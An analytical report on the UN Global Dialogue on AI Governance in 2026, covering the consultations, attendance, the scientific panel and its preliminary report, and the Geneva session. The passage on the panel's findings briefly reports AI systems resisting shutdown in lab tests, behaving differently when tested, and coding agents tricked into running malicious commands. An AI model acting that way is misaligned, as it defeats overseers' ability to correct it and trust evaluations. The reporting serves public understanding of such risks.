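Many more people took part in writing than in person. The Co-Chairs and the secretariat began consulting in January 2026 through thematic, regional and online meetings. The Co-Chairs also wrote to stakeholders asking for their priorities and proposals. *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the reply from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, gives the date of that letter as 18 March. Governments, organisations and individuals could all answer an online questionnaire until 30 April. The UN received 1,532 separate submissions.

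*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. This is unusual, because companies and governments from rich countries tend to dominate the debate. Governments can only have sent a small minority of the submissions, since even one from each of the 193 member states would have made up about one in eight.

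The best-known result is that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as their top priority, while most other groups chose safety, as the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) announced on the opening day. The subject of transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did the social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic effects of AI. The ITU gave no percentages and did not say which groups put safety first.

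The questionnaire results don't establish that governments care about development and everyone else cares about safety. A joint answer from CCG, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, and GNI, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, reproduces the questions (CCG and GNI, 2026). Respondents could tick up to four of the resolution's seven topics, without ranking them. A group's top topic is therefore presumably the one its members ticked most often. A government that ticked both capacity-building and safety counted once for each. Without the percentages, we can't tell whether safety came second among governments by one tick or by a hundred.

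The "safety" option also covered a wide range of concerns. CCG and GNI ticked "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", along with capacity-building, interoperability and human rights. But they said the Dialogue should move beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological threats and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also mentioned the working conditions of people who label data for AI systems. Because their tick still counted towards safety, the safety result doesn't reliably measure support for UN discussion of loss of control over advanced AI.

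The survey was not a representative sample of world opinion, because people chose whether to answer, organised groups knew about the deadline, and an individual's form counted as one submission just as a ministry's did. The ITU was also generous in reporting "consensus" that the process should continue, since only about a third of submissions, more than 500, asked for this. The rest may well have agreed, but they did not say so.

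Even so, the basic contrast between governments and the rest is believable. It fits the G77's demands in the 2025 negotiations, and for a ministry with no computing power and few AI specialists, capacity comes before most other questions.

The treatment of human rights is the best evidence that the consultations changed something. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that, at a press briefing before the session, Tammsaar expected human rights to run through all the discussions but said stakeholders also wanted a separate theme. The Co-Chairs gave human rights one of the four thematic clusters, though they might have done so anyway, since the resolution lists human rights among its topics. Member states accepted the plan too. The Co-Chairs said governments had received their draft well, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's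 *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*, an account of a meeting by another German political foundation.

### How many came?

Published attendance figures differ by more than a thousand people. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the lower figures, which come from the Co-Chairs' summary. The higher figures come from Tammsaar's remarks to journalists on the first day, in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and from *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

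| Account | Countries | Participants | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Chairs' summary, September 2026 | 163 delegations | over 3,000 | over 1,000 |
| Tammsaar, 6 July 2026 | about 170 | over 4,000 | 1,800 |
| EEAS | more than 170 | over 4,200 | not given |

Two of the three rows come from Tammsaar, who also co-wrote the summary. He gave the higher numbers on the first day, before the final attendance could be known. (The automatic transcript garbles his count of countries, but he seems to have meant 170.) Registration had closed eleven days earlier, so his figures were probably registrations. The summary came out two months later, when the secretariat had had time to check who attended. If the first figures were registrations and the summary's were attendance, about a quarter of those who registered did not attend, which would not be surprising for a free event that many people needed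 a visa and a plane ticket to reach.

The two country figures may also measure different things. The summary counts delegations, while the EEAS refers to "representatives from more than 170 countries", which could include a researcher or campaigner whose government sent no delegation. This is an inference, because none of the accounts defines its terms. The safest figures for actual attendance are 163 delegations and more than 3,000 people.

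All 193 member states were invited, but some did not attend. Any claim that they all did may come from the opening speech by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who said that "193 nations" were stepping through an open door together. Tammsaar said the same day that some were missing and that he hoped to bring in the rest in 2027.

The lower figure is still high. If all 163 delegations represented member states, 30 states were absent. The Advisory Body had found 118 countries in none of the seven main AI initiatives, and even if all 30 absent states were among them, 88 of the 118 were in Geneva. Most of the countries the Dialogue was meant for therefore attended, but it is less clear whether they could say much, given the 70 speaking slots.

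### What stakeholders wanted, and what the Co-Chairs answered

Business and civil society made similar complaints about access, though for different reasons. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked for companies to take part "on equal footing with governments", arguing that companies know how AI is built and used in practice. Companies did not get this in the plenary, where they could only listen to three and a half hours of government speeches. When the UN promises "equal footing", it means equality among countries.

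CCG and GNI wanted an advisory group of governments, companies, academics and campaigners to guide the Dialogue, and working groups to prepare proposals between the first and second sessions. They asked for quotas for civil society and academic speakers, help with visas and travel, and translation beyond the UN's six official languages. They also wanted the UN to publish summaries explaining how it had used people's contributions.

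The advisory group and working groups would give the Dialogue some continuity between sessions, but an already stretched secretariat would have to support them. Quotas are hard to design because someone would have to decide whether a university institute with corporate funding counts as academia or industry, and whether a large foundation from a rich country should fill the same kind of seat as a village radio network.

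After the session, five coalitions of civil society groups set out what had gone wrong in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the Co-Chairs' commitment to bringing in different participants, but found that governments and stakeholders had few chances to talk to each other directly. Women and Indigenous Peoples, they wrote, had too little representation. Some of their nine procedural recommendations are very practical:

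- help people, especially from developing countries, to get visas;
- tell speakers explicitly that they are on the list, and confirm it;
- settle changes to panels at least two weeks beforehand;
- explain what the co-chairs and facilitators of each discussion are supposed to do;
- let people who could not attend, or who attended but did not get to speak, contribute in another way.

These requests suggest that some people arrived in Geneva without knowing whether they would speak. Most of the requests would be easy to grant. Visas are the exception, and they will matter more in 2027 because the United States decides who may enter for a meeting in New York. The coalitions also urged the 2027 Co-Chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that is open to all kinds of participants and falls about halfway between the Dialogue's two sessions.

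Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, rates the Dialogue "partly open", the middle of three grades. It also warns campaigners not to assume that a place at one session guarantees a place at the next.

Several of the critics had speaking roles. A speaker from the Global Network Initiative sat on a plenary panel on the second day, and the programme listed Urvashi Aneja, who co-wrote the analysis of the submissions, on a panel about AI divides. The first day's programme also included the deputy secretary-general of the International Chamber of Commerce, a vice-president of Google and the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Well-known organisations could clearly get speaking slots. The complaints are more convincing as a description of what happened to everyone else, and the people best placed to make them may never have reached Geneva.

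The Co-Chairs largely agreed with the aim but pointed to the limits of their mandate. On the first day, Tammsaar called the participation of many kinds of stakeholders "the essence of this dialogue", but said they could not do everything in the two days the Assembly had set. López told journalists that governments and stakeholders had asked for "more than simple speeches". Her answer was the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, a website where governments and organisations can present their projects and look for partners. By the UN's count, it displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives at the first session.

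The Co-Chairs also went to hear from stakeholders afterwards. On 8 July they spoke at a Geneva meeting that CCG and the Global Network Initiative organised for civil society, academics, companies and international bodies, according to the Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. They were not obliged to attend, which supports the coalitions' praise for their commitment.

Organisations can use the Partnerships Hub to advertise a training course or a testing tool, and some governments may find that useful. But the Hub does not address the main complaint, because it gives organisations no say in what governments discuss or agree. The UN's own definition of inclusion requires more than this, including a real chance to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". Stakeholders can hold the UN to that definition only if it shows which of their proposals it used and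 why it left out the others, as CCG and GNI had asked.

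## How does the scientific panel feed into the Dialogue?

Resolution 79/325 makes the presentation of the Panel's annual report a fixed part of every session, so the Panel, unlike companies and campaigners, did not have to apply for speaking time in Geneva. Scientists are meant to tell governments what AI can do, where it helps or harms people and what nobody yet knows, so that governments can then discuss what to do about it.

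### The Panel's rules and members

The UN General Assembly limited the Panel's 40 members to analysing existing research, so they do not run their own experiments. They must give the UN one summary report a year and can add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments that outsiders have no reliable way to check a company's safety tests, but it can't advise them to require outside checks.

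To fill the seats, the Secretary-General had to publish an open call with selection criteria and recommend 40 names to the Assembly. He had to consider expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, as well as governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates, or at least 65 for every seat. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each.

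The members elect two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They can also elect as many as three vice-chairs. The co-chairs they chose are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who chaired the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate from the Philippines.

During the 2025 negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Under the final text, governments appoint the members but do not supervise them.

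Member states had reached consensus in August 2025, but the Panel's appointment in February 2026 went to a vote. A United Nations press release records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States had requested the vote and, according to Digital Watch, strongly objected to the Panel's creation. Six months earlier, it had let the resolution pass while rejecting a few passages. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that a vote had been called. The American objection did not stop the appointments, and two Americans serve on the Panel, but the country with most of the world's AI computing power has formally opposed the UN body that studies AI.

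Members' terms run until 11 February 2029. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it does not specify who reviews them or when a member with a conflict should step aside.

### From the Panel to the Dialogue

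Under the resolution, the Panel publishes an annual report and presents it to governments at the Dialogue. Its co-chairs can also hold an exchange with the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel can issue thematic briefs at any time.

The order of these steps was awkward in 2026, because governments questioned the co-chairs before seeing the Panel's report. Bengio and Ressa met the Assembly on 19 June, the Panel published its report on 1 July, and the Dialogue opened on 6 July. That left governments five days, including a weekend, to read 58 pages. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows their keen interest in the report. The European Union alone asked about a dozen questions, and the G77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". The co-chairs' closing replies lasted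 about 13 minutes, though governments could also send questions in writing.

After the presentation in Geneva, the Panel has no further formal influence on governments. No rule obliges a state to accept a finding, dispute it or explain why it has not acted. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs may choose topics without regard to the report. The Dialogue also cannot act on the findings by itself, because it is "not a regulatory or enforcement body", according to the United Nations' page of questions about the Panel.

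A less obvious gap is that paragraph 8, on the common understandings due in 2027, does not mention the Panel's report. It requires governments to take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from "other stakeholders". A finding on the reliability of safety tests, for example, is guaranteed to reach the 2027 talks only if the Co-Chairs' summary includes it; otherwise someone has to raise it. The 2027 Co-Chairs could fix this without new rules by putting the report on the agenda of the consultations.

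Suggestions can also go from the Dialogue to the Panel. The Assembly dropped the requirement to pass participants' ideas to the Panel, but the Panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and is ready to accept new tasks from member states.

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The Panel first met in March 2026, four months before the Geneva Dialogue. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years over each assessment, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three. Those cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts. The Panel didn't have that time, or a formal system yet for consulting outsiders, so it called its first report "preliminary". The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

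The members divided the work among seven groups, one for each domain:

1. AI science, its advances and where it may go next;
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
3. economic effects;
4. security, systems and the environment;
5. human rights, information and democracy;
6. culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
7. management, governance and reliability.

Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. They met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 meetings online. A smaller team, with at least one volunteer from each group, made urgent editorial decisions. Ressa told journalists that the writing took about a month and a half.

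The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 people "build toward the center" because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She therefore called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her description of how committees work is fair, but a member who thought the report too alarming could also have compromised.

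The haste shows in places. In the main text, the Panel writes that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives the figure as over 60% of jobs, changes the starting year to 1945 and omits the country. The Panel also repeats the figure of 118 countries outside the main discussions on AI governance, citing the UN's trade and development agency. It does not mention that the UN's Advisory Body had counted participation in only seven selected initiatives. These errors do not affect the main findings, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

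### What the Panel found

The first main finding is that AI capabilities are improving faster than the ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific reasoning at doctoral level, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. These figures run only to May 2026, and newer models have already scored well above 45% on Humanity's Last Exam.

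The Panel also found that a few companies in two countries do most of the work at the frontier.

| Measure (2025) | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Private companies built 91% of the notable models. The United States has five times as much of this computing power as China but produced less than twice as many models. China's smaller share of the hardware has therefore not kept its developers from building notable models, though a count of models doesn't measure their quality. Concentration is even greater further up the supply chain, where the Panel says ASML (chip-making machines), TSMC (advanced chip production) and Nvidia (chip design) each hold 80% or more of their markets.

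On safeguards, the Panel reports that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so good results are hard to trust. Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Leading developers hold back models they judge too risky, but they set the thresholds themselves, and there is no standard outside check. Governments mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

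Much of the report concerns more familiar benefits and harms. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening worked because clinics could treat the people it identified. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved practice results in mathematics by 48%, but those students did worse in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave hints improved practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later results. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

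The Panel also acknowledges what it doesn't know. It cannot tell whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to economy-wide growth. Relative employment has fallen by about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but the size of that risk "remain[s] poorly understood". The Panel includes criminal or terrorist misuse of biology or chemistry in its remit and leaves out military uses, which is a sensible reading of the resolution's limit to civilian AI.

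The emphasis shifted slightly as these findings reached the Dialogue. On 1 July, Ressa gave journalists three headlines: progress is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. Five days later, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening, António Guterres cited the science in warning delegates about speed, power and truth. His third warning was about disinformation instead of control. Disinformation is also in the report and is Ressa's own subject. Guterres mentioned falling human oversight under speed but not the laboratory evidence of systems resisting shutdown, so a delegate who relied on the speech would have missed one of the Panel's most serious findings.

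Even so, the report seems to have widened the discussion. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting of AI policy specialists on 23 July. Participants thought the Panel had given the UN a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building to cover safety and security.

### Why the co-chairs made no recommendations

Journalists repeatedly pressed Bengio and Ressa on this at a press conference on 1 July, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. One asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in June and had only just allowed them back. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

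The resolution formally rules out policy recommendations by the Panel, and Bengio also defended this rule. He argued that mixing facts with preferences compromises the facts. If the Panel recommended policies, he said, governments would fight over its work as they have fought over the IPCC's summary, which would make the Panel less able to supply evidence. He said that people who had seen those fights had advised the Panel to keep facts and preferences separate. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

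A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had also spent years describing a problem, and that this hadn't worked. Bengio answered that the Dialogue has the political mandate and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do. Ressa said the prescribing would happen in Geneva.

Bengio's argument for separating the two roles is good, particularly for a Panel that the United States already opposes. Ressa expected too much of the Dialogue. The scientists passed the question of what to do to the Geneva session, which could not decide it because the session could end only in a summary that no government had approved. She seemed aware of the problem. Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, quotes her asking of the UN before the session, "will its Member States move?"

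The Panel does not always keep to its own position. Governments that wanted recommendations can find a few in its report, although the Panel does not call them that. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform for talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

### The dispute over independence

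On 8 July, two days after the Dialogue opened, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether readers had good reason to trust the report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the Panel asks for trust without showing how it protects its independence from companies and governments, though they found no evidence that anyone had captured it.

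Their points about money and private interests are well supported. The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from technology, but it does not give amounts or conditions. It has not published members' declarations of interest, and the list of members at the front of the report gives their countries but not their employers. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them.

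The critics' uncertainty about whether governments filter the Panel's work, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summary line by line, is easier to address. The resolution provides for no such approval, and the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The editors who helped with the drafting came from the United Nations University and answered to the Panel on substance. But the secretariat sits within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, and the Panel depends on donations to meet. On 19 June, Bengio asked the governments present to help pay for more in-person meetings.

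The Panel warns that developers largely test their own systems, but the critics argue that it relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They cite the doubling time for software tasks, which is a weak example because the estimate comes from METR, an independent evaluator. The box on cyberattacks supports their argument better, because there the Panel draws on Anthropic's own publications about its Mythos model and does not explain how it allowed for the company's interest in the results.

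Tucker and colleagues also think the Panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. The contents do not really support this, since five of the eight headline findings concern unequal access, languages, local conditions, disinformation and human rights. But the critics are right that the Panel has not explained how it ranked its topics. Bengio told the Assembly only that members had chosen the most pressing themes for policy.

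They make five proposals:

- publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements;
- publish meeting summaries, submissions and responses to outside experts;
- show competing scientific views, with a stated level of confidence in each;
- publish members' interests and donors' terms, and set up a conflict-of-interest committee that can exclude members from a decision;
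- pool donations and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

Neither the Panel nor its co-chairs appear to have answered the article directly. The closest thing to a reply predates it. On 19 June, Ressa responded to an EU question about how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies and AI laboratories. She pointed to the balanced membership, members' personal capacity, collective drafting and continued contact with every region, according to the United Nations transcript. She also said that any member can object to a passage and that "that dissent stays visible". The published report shows disagreements between studies but not between members, though members' dissent may be visible inside the Panel. None of her four points explains what happens when a member's employer has a stake in a finding.

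Publishing the declarations would be the cheapest remedy, and the Panel could ask its members to do it without waiting for the Assembly.

### Thematic briefs and the second session

The Panel uses thematic briefs to keep up with AI, which changes too quickly for an annual report alone. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation wrote on 12 November 2026 that the Panel had started publishing them. In its July report, the Panel had proposed briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and said others could cover space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets.

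The EU had suggested nine subjects in June. Its list and the Panel's both include the environment and children, but only the EU's includes cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors. The Panel's list is open-ended, so governments that want better evidence on frontier risk before the New York session can still ask for a brief on it.

De Mooij urges the 2027 Co-Chairs to use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for structuring the second session and for the consultations on common understandings. He thinks the Panel's science and the Dialogue's political process are most valuable together. The Co-Chairs still have to decide on a timetable, themes and how to run the consultations, and the Panel's findings could inform each decision.

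Whether this works depends largely on timing. If the Panel again publishes its annual report five days before the session, the Co-Chairs will have chosen their themes without it, and the latest full assessment they have will use figures from May 2026. Releasing the report earlier would help, as would publishing briefs in time for the consultations. The Co-Chairs could also ask for one of the Panel's exchanges with the Assembly to be held early in 2027, while governments can still change the programme.

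## What happened at the first session in Geneva?

On 25 September 2025, more than nine months before the Dialogue's first session, Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, chaired a ceremonial launch in New York for governments and stakeholders. The Dialogue had rules by then but no Co-Chairs, and the Panel had no members. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) told the meeting that changes that once took decades or centuries now happen in months.

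The day before, at a Security Council debate, the United States had strongly opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that this cast doubt on the Dialogue's future and on whether it would be meaningful. The doubt about its future now looks excessive, since 163 delegations came to Geneva, but whether the Dialogue is meaningful is harder to settle.

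Baerbock appointed the first Co-Chairs on 31 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025). She chose Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, who had a little over eight months to prepare. Aneja and Gupta read the choice as a shift away from the usual Western countries, which fits El Salvador but not Estonia, a member of both the EU and NATO. Both countries are small and neither is home to a leading AI developer, so the Co-Chairs had no such company to protect.

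### From seven topics to four clusters

The Co-Chairs, López and Tammsaar, had to fit the resolution's seven topics into two days. They could hardly drop any, because governments had bargained over the list for months and some items were concessions to developing countries. The Co-Chairs grouped the topics into four clusters. With two discussions running at a time, this took two slots in the timetable instead of the four that seven separate discussions would have needed. The United Nations website shows the groupings.

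| Thematic cluster | Topics from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; interoperability |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

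The Co-Chairs included every topic, which spared them an argument about what to leave out. But the grouping also influenced what delegates would discuss. The Co-Chairs put open models in the cluster on AI divides, which framed them as a cheap way for poorer countries to use and adapt AI. If they had put open models under safety, delegates would have had more reason to ask what happens when anyone can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards.

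Human oversight was grouped with human rights, where it suggests an official who answers for a decision about an arrest or a welfare claim. It could also have been grouped with safety, where it would more naturally have meant the ability to stop a system that ignores instructions. Neither placement is wrong, and speakers were free to discuss either meaning, but most people prepare remarks to suit the title of the session.

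The Co-Chairs also called the first cluster "opportunities and implications", although the resolution lists only the "implications" of AI. Adding "opportunities" probably made the cluster more attractive to governments that see AI mainly as a route to growth.

The two clusters on Monday got an hour less than the two on Tuesday. Capacity-building, governments' top priority in the consultations, shared a two-hour session with open-source AI. Governments could return to capacity-building in the plenary, but they gave prepared speeches there.

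On 13 May, the Co-Chairs invited applications to lead these discussions. They reported in a letter on 8 June that they had received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations (United Nations, 2026), so many applicants must have asked for more than one cluster. There were eight places, with roughly 25 applicants for each.

### The two days

The United Nations programme came to about fifteen hours, three more than two ordinary UN working days. In Geneva time, it ran as follows.

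| Day | Time | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 08:20–09:30 | Opening ceremony |
| | 09:30–10:30 | Presentation of the Panel's report |
| | 10:30–12:30 | Government speeches |
| | 12:30–13:30 | Stakeholder plenary |
| | 15:00–17:00 | Clusters on opportunities and on AI divides, in parallel |
| 7 July | 09:00–12:00 | Clusters on safe AI and on human rights, in parallel |
| | 13:30–15:00 | Existing AI governance initiatives |
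| | 15:00–16:30 | Government speeches, continued |
| | 16:30–18:00 | "Dialogue of Dialogues" |
| | 18:00–18:30 | Closing ceremony |

Someone attending alone could follow at most two clusters in full. The choice was awkward on Tuesday morning, when specialists in safety and human rights were in different rooms, although both work on how to hold AI developers to account.

The session opened with a ten-minute performance by the composer Gadi Sassoon that combined music, AI agents and robotics. López then called Geneva a starting point and said that taking part effectively requires skills, infrastructure, financing and institutions as well as a place at the meeting.

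Tammsaar said the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", according to the automatic United Nations transcript. He also hoped the Dialogue could start "a sort of San Francisco moment for AI". Governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, so the comparison implies a founding treaty, which the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate. The first aim better describes what the Co-Chairs had organised.

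Baerbock compared AI with earlier inventions that people had time to adapt to. The steam engine changed factory work over years, she said, and people had slowed the spread of nuclear technology because of the danger of nuclear weapons.

### Guterres's four priorities

António Guterres gave the most detailed speech of the opening. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the UN's press release of his remarks, set out four priorities:

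1. **Safety.** He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He then turned to children and proposed a pledge for AI companies.
2. **Red lines.** Human rights are "not negotiable", he said. In justice, healthcare and policing, machines can inform a decision, but a human must make it and answer for it.
3. **Capacity.** Private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before. Next to that, he called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error".
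4. **Transparency.** He asked every major AI company to disclose how much carbon, water and land its systems use, and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

Guterres used "transparency", his fourth priority, to mean environmental reporting. In the resolution, transparency is grouped with accountability and human oversight, and concerns how AI systems work and who is responsible for them. *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, correctly lists the four priorities as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, but a reader who sees only that list will probably take transparency in its usual sense.

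Other accounts departed further from Guterres's speech. The UN's own headline mentions safety, human rights and transparency but omits capacity, the priority of most interest to developing countries. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports Guterres as saying that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". In the speech, he applied that phrase to the standards that AI systems with global reach must meet, and he did not mention a future agreement on AI as a whole.

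To build capacity, he asked governments to support two projects. One is a UN-backed network of training and cooperation centres, for which more than 20 countries had already nominated institutions. The other is a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations on the fund shortly. None of this required a decision in Geneva. The Assembly would have to deal with the fund, and companies would have to act on most of the rest.

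Guterres also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control. He acknowledged that the Dialogue is about civilian AI but argued that "AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips have reached the battlefield.

### What people argued about in the clusters

The UN wanted the thematic discussions to produce practical ideas and "possible priority actions" that the Co-Chairs could use in their summary, according to its programme. In the cluster on opportunities, several speakers pressed for changes to the Dialogue itself. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) wanted the environment "named clearly on the agenda" in 2027, according to the transcript. Governments had adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI at UNEP's assembly the previous December, and UNEP was looking for partners to carry it out. The UN Industrial Development Organization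 asked for the Dialogue to be more than an exchange of views.

UNEP had identified a real gap, because the resolution's list of implications includes social and technical ones but not environmental ones. As a result, one of Guterres's four priorities had no obvious place in the clusters. The 2027 Co-Chairs can correct this without asking the Assembly, because the seven topics are only examples.

In the debate about AI divides, people disagreed more about how to close the gap than about whether it exists. One remedy is to give people in poorer countries access to AI systems built elsewhere. The other is to build those countries' capacity to also adapt, test and regulate AI, or develop their own. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a widening technological gap that affects middle powers as well as developing countries.

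Providing access is cheaper and faster than building capacity, and a company can do it by cutting its prices. But access leaves a country dependent on a foreign supplier, which may change its terms or withdraw a model. Capacity gives a government more control but requires years of spending on universities, electricity and public institutions. Companies that sell AI services have a commercial interest in access because wider use brings them more customers. On the second day, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned of a widening digital divide and discussed how far AI use had spread, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

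The Co-Chairs favoured the emphasis on capacity. CADE reports that their summary stresses the need to move beyond access, so that developing countries can shape and govern AI, and records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The two positions may still be reconciled. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, identifies universal access as the theme most likely to produce commitments, provided that countries also gain the ability to set conditions on it. The argument is persuasive because access fits the UN's development work and few countries would speak against it, although governments still have to decide who pays.

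Governments split more clearly over human rights, at least in the statements they brought to Geneva. The same article compares these statements and concludes that governments are divided over the need for a human rights-based approach. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. The statements of Türkiye, Japan, the G77 and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building do not mention human rights.

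That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. A speaker with three or five minutes leaves out a great deal, so failing to mention human rights does not imply opposing them. Uruguay read out the G77's statement, which does not mention human rights, and submitted one of its own that does. A statement for more than 130 countries contains what they can all accept in a few paragraphs, so it does not reliably show any one member's position. Japan is also on the list, so the division is not simply between rich and poor countries. The comparison does show that many governments did not consider human rights important enough to mention when time was short.

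### The last afternoon

More than 60 ministers came to Geneva. Ministers generally arrive with prepared statements, and in the government plenary they had little opportunity to respond to earlier speakers.

The final plenary was meant to correct this. Its title, "Dialogue of Dialogues", came from Tammsaar's hope of connecting the many separate forums on AI, and the UN planned the session as a moderated exchange about the main messages of the two days. Civil society had a prominent part, with Chima (2026) giving *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* for the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of groups that work on internet rights and access. The exchange lasted 90 minutes and led straight into the closing ceremony, so participants who found they agreed on something had no time to work out the details.

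Many speakers in Geneva, including Guterres, called for something like an inclusive and collaborative global system of AI governance. Xinhua's closing report opened by saying that the Dialogue itself "has called for" such a system, but governments adopted no text, so the Dialogue as a body made no such call.

### Two hubs and a pledge

Before the session, López told journalists that the process aimed at tangible outcomes, Digital Watch reported. People have since described at least four things as results of the session, and these differ a good deal in origin and weight. The resolution requires only one of them, the Co-Chairs' summary.

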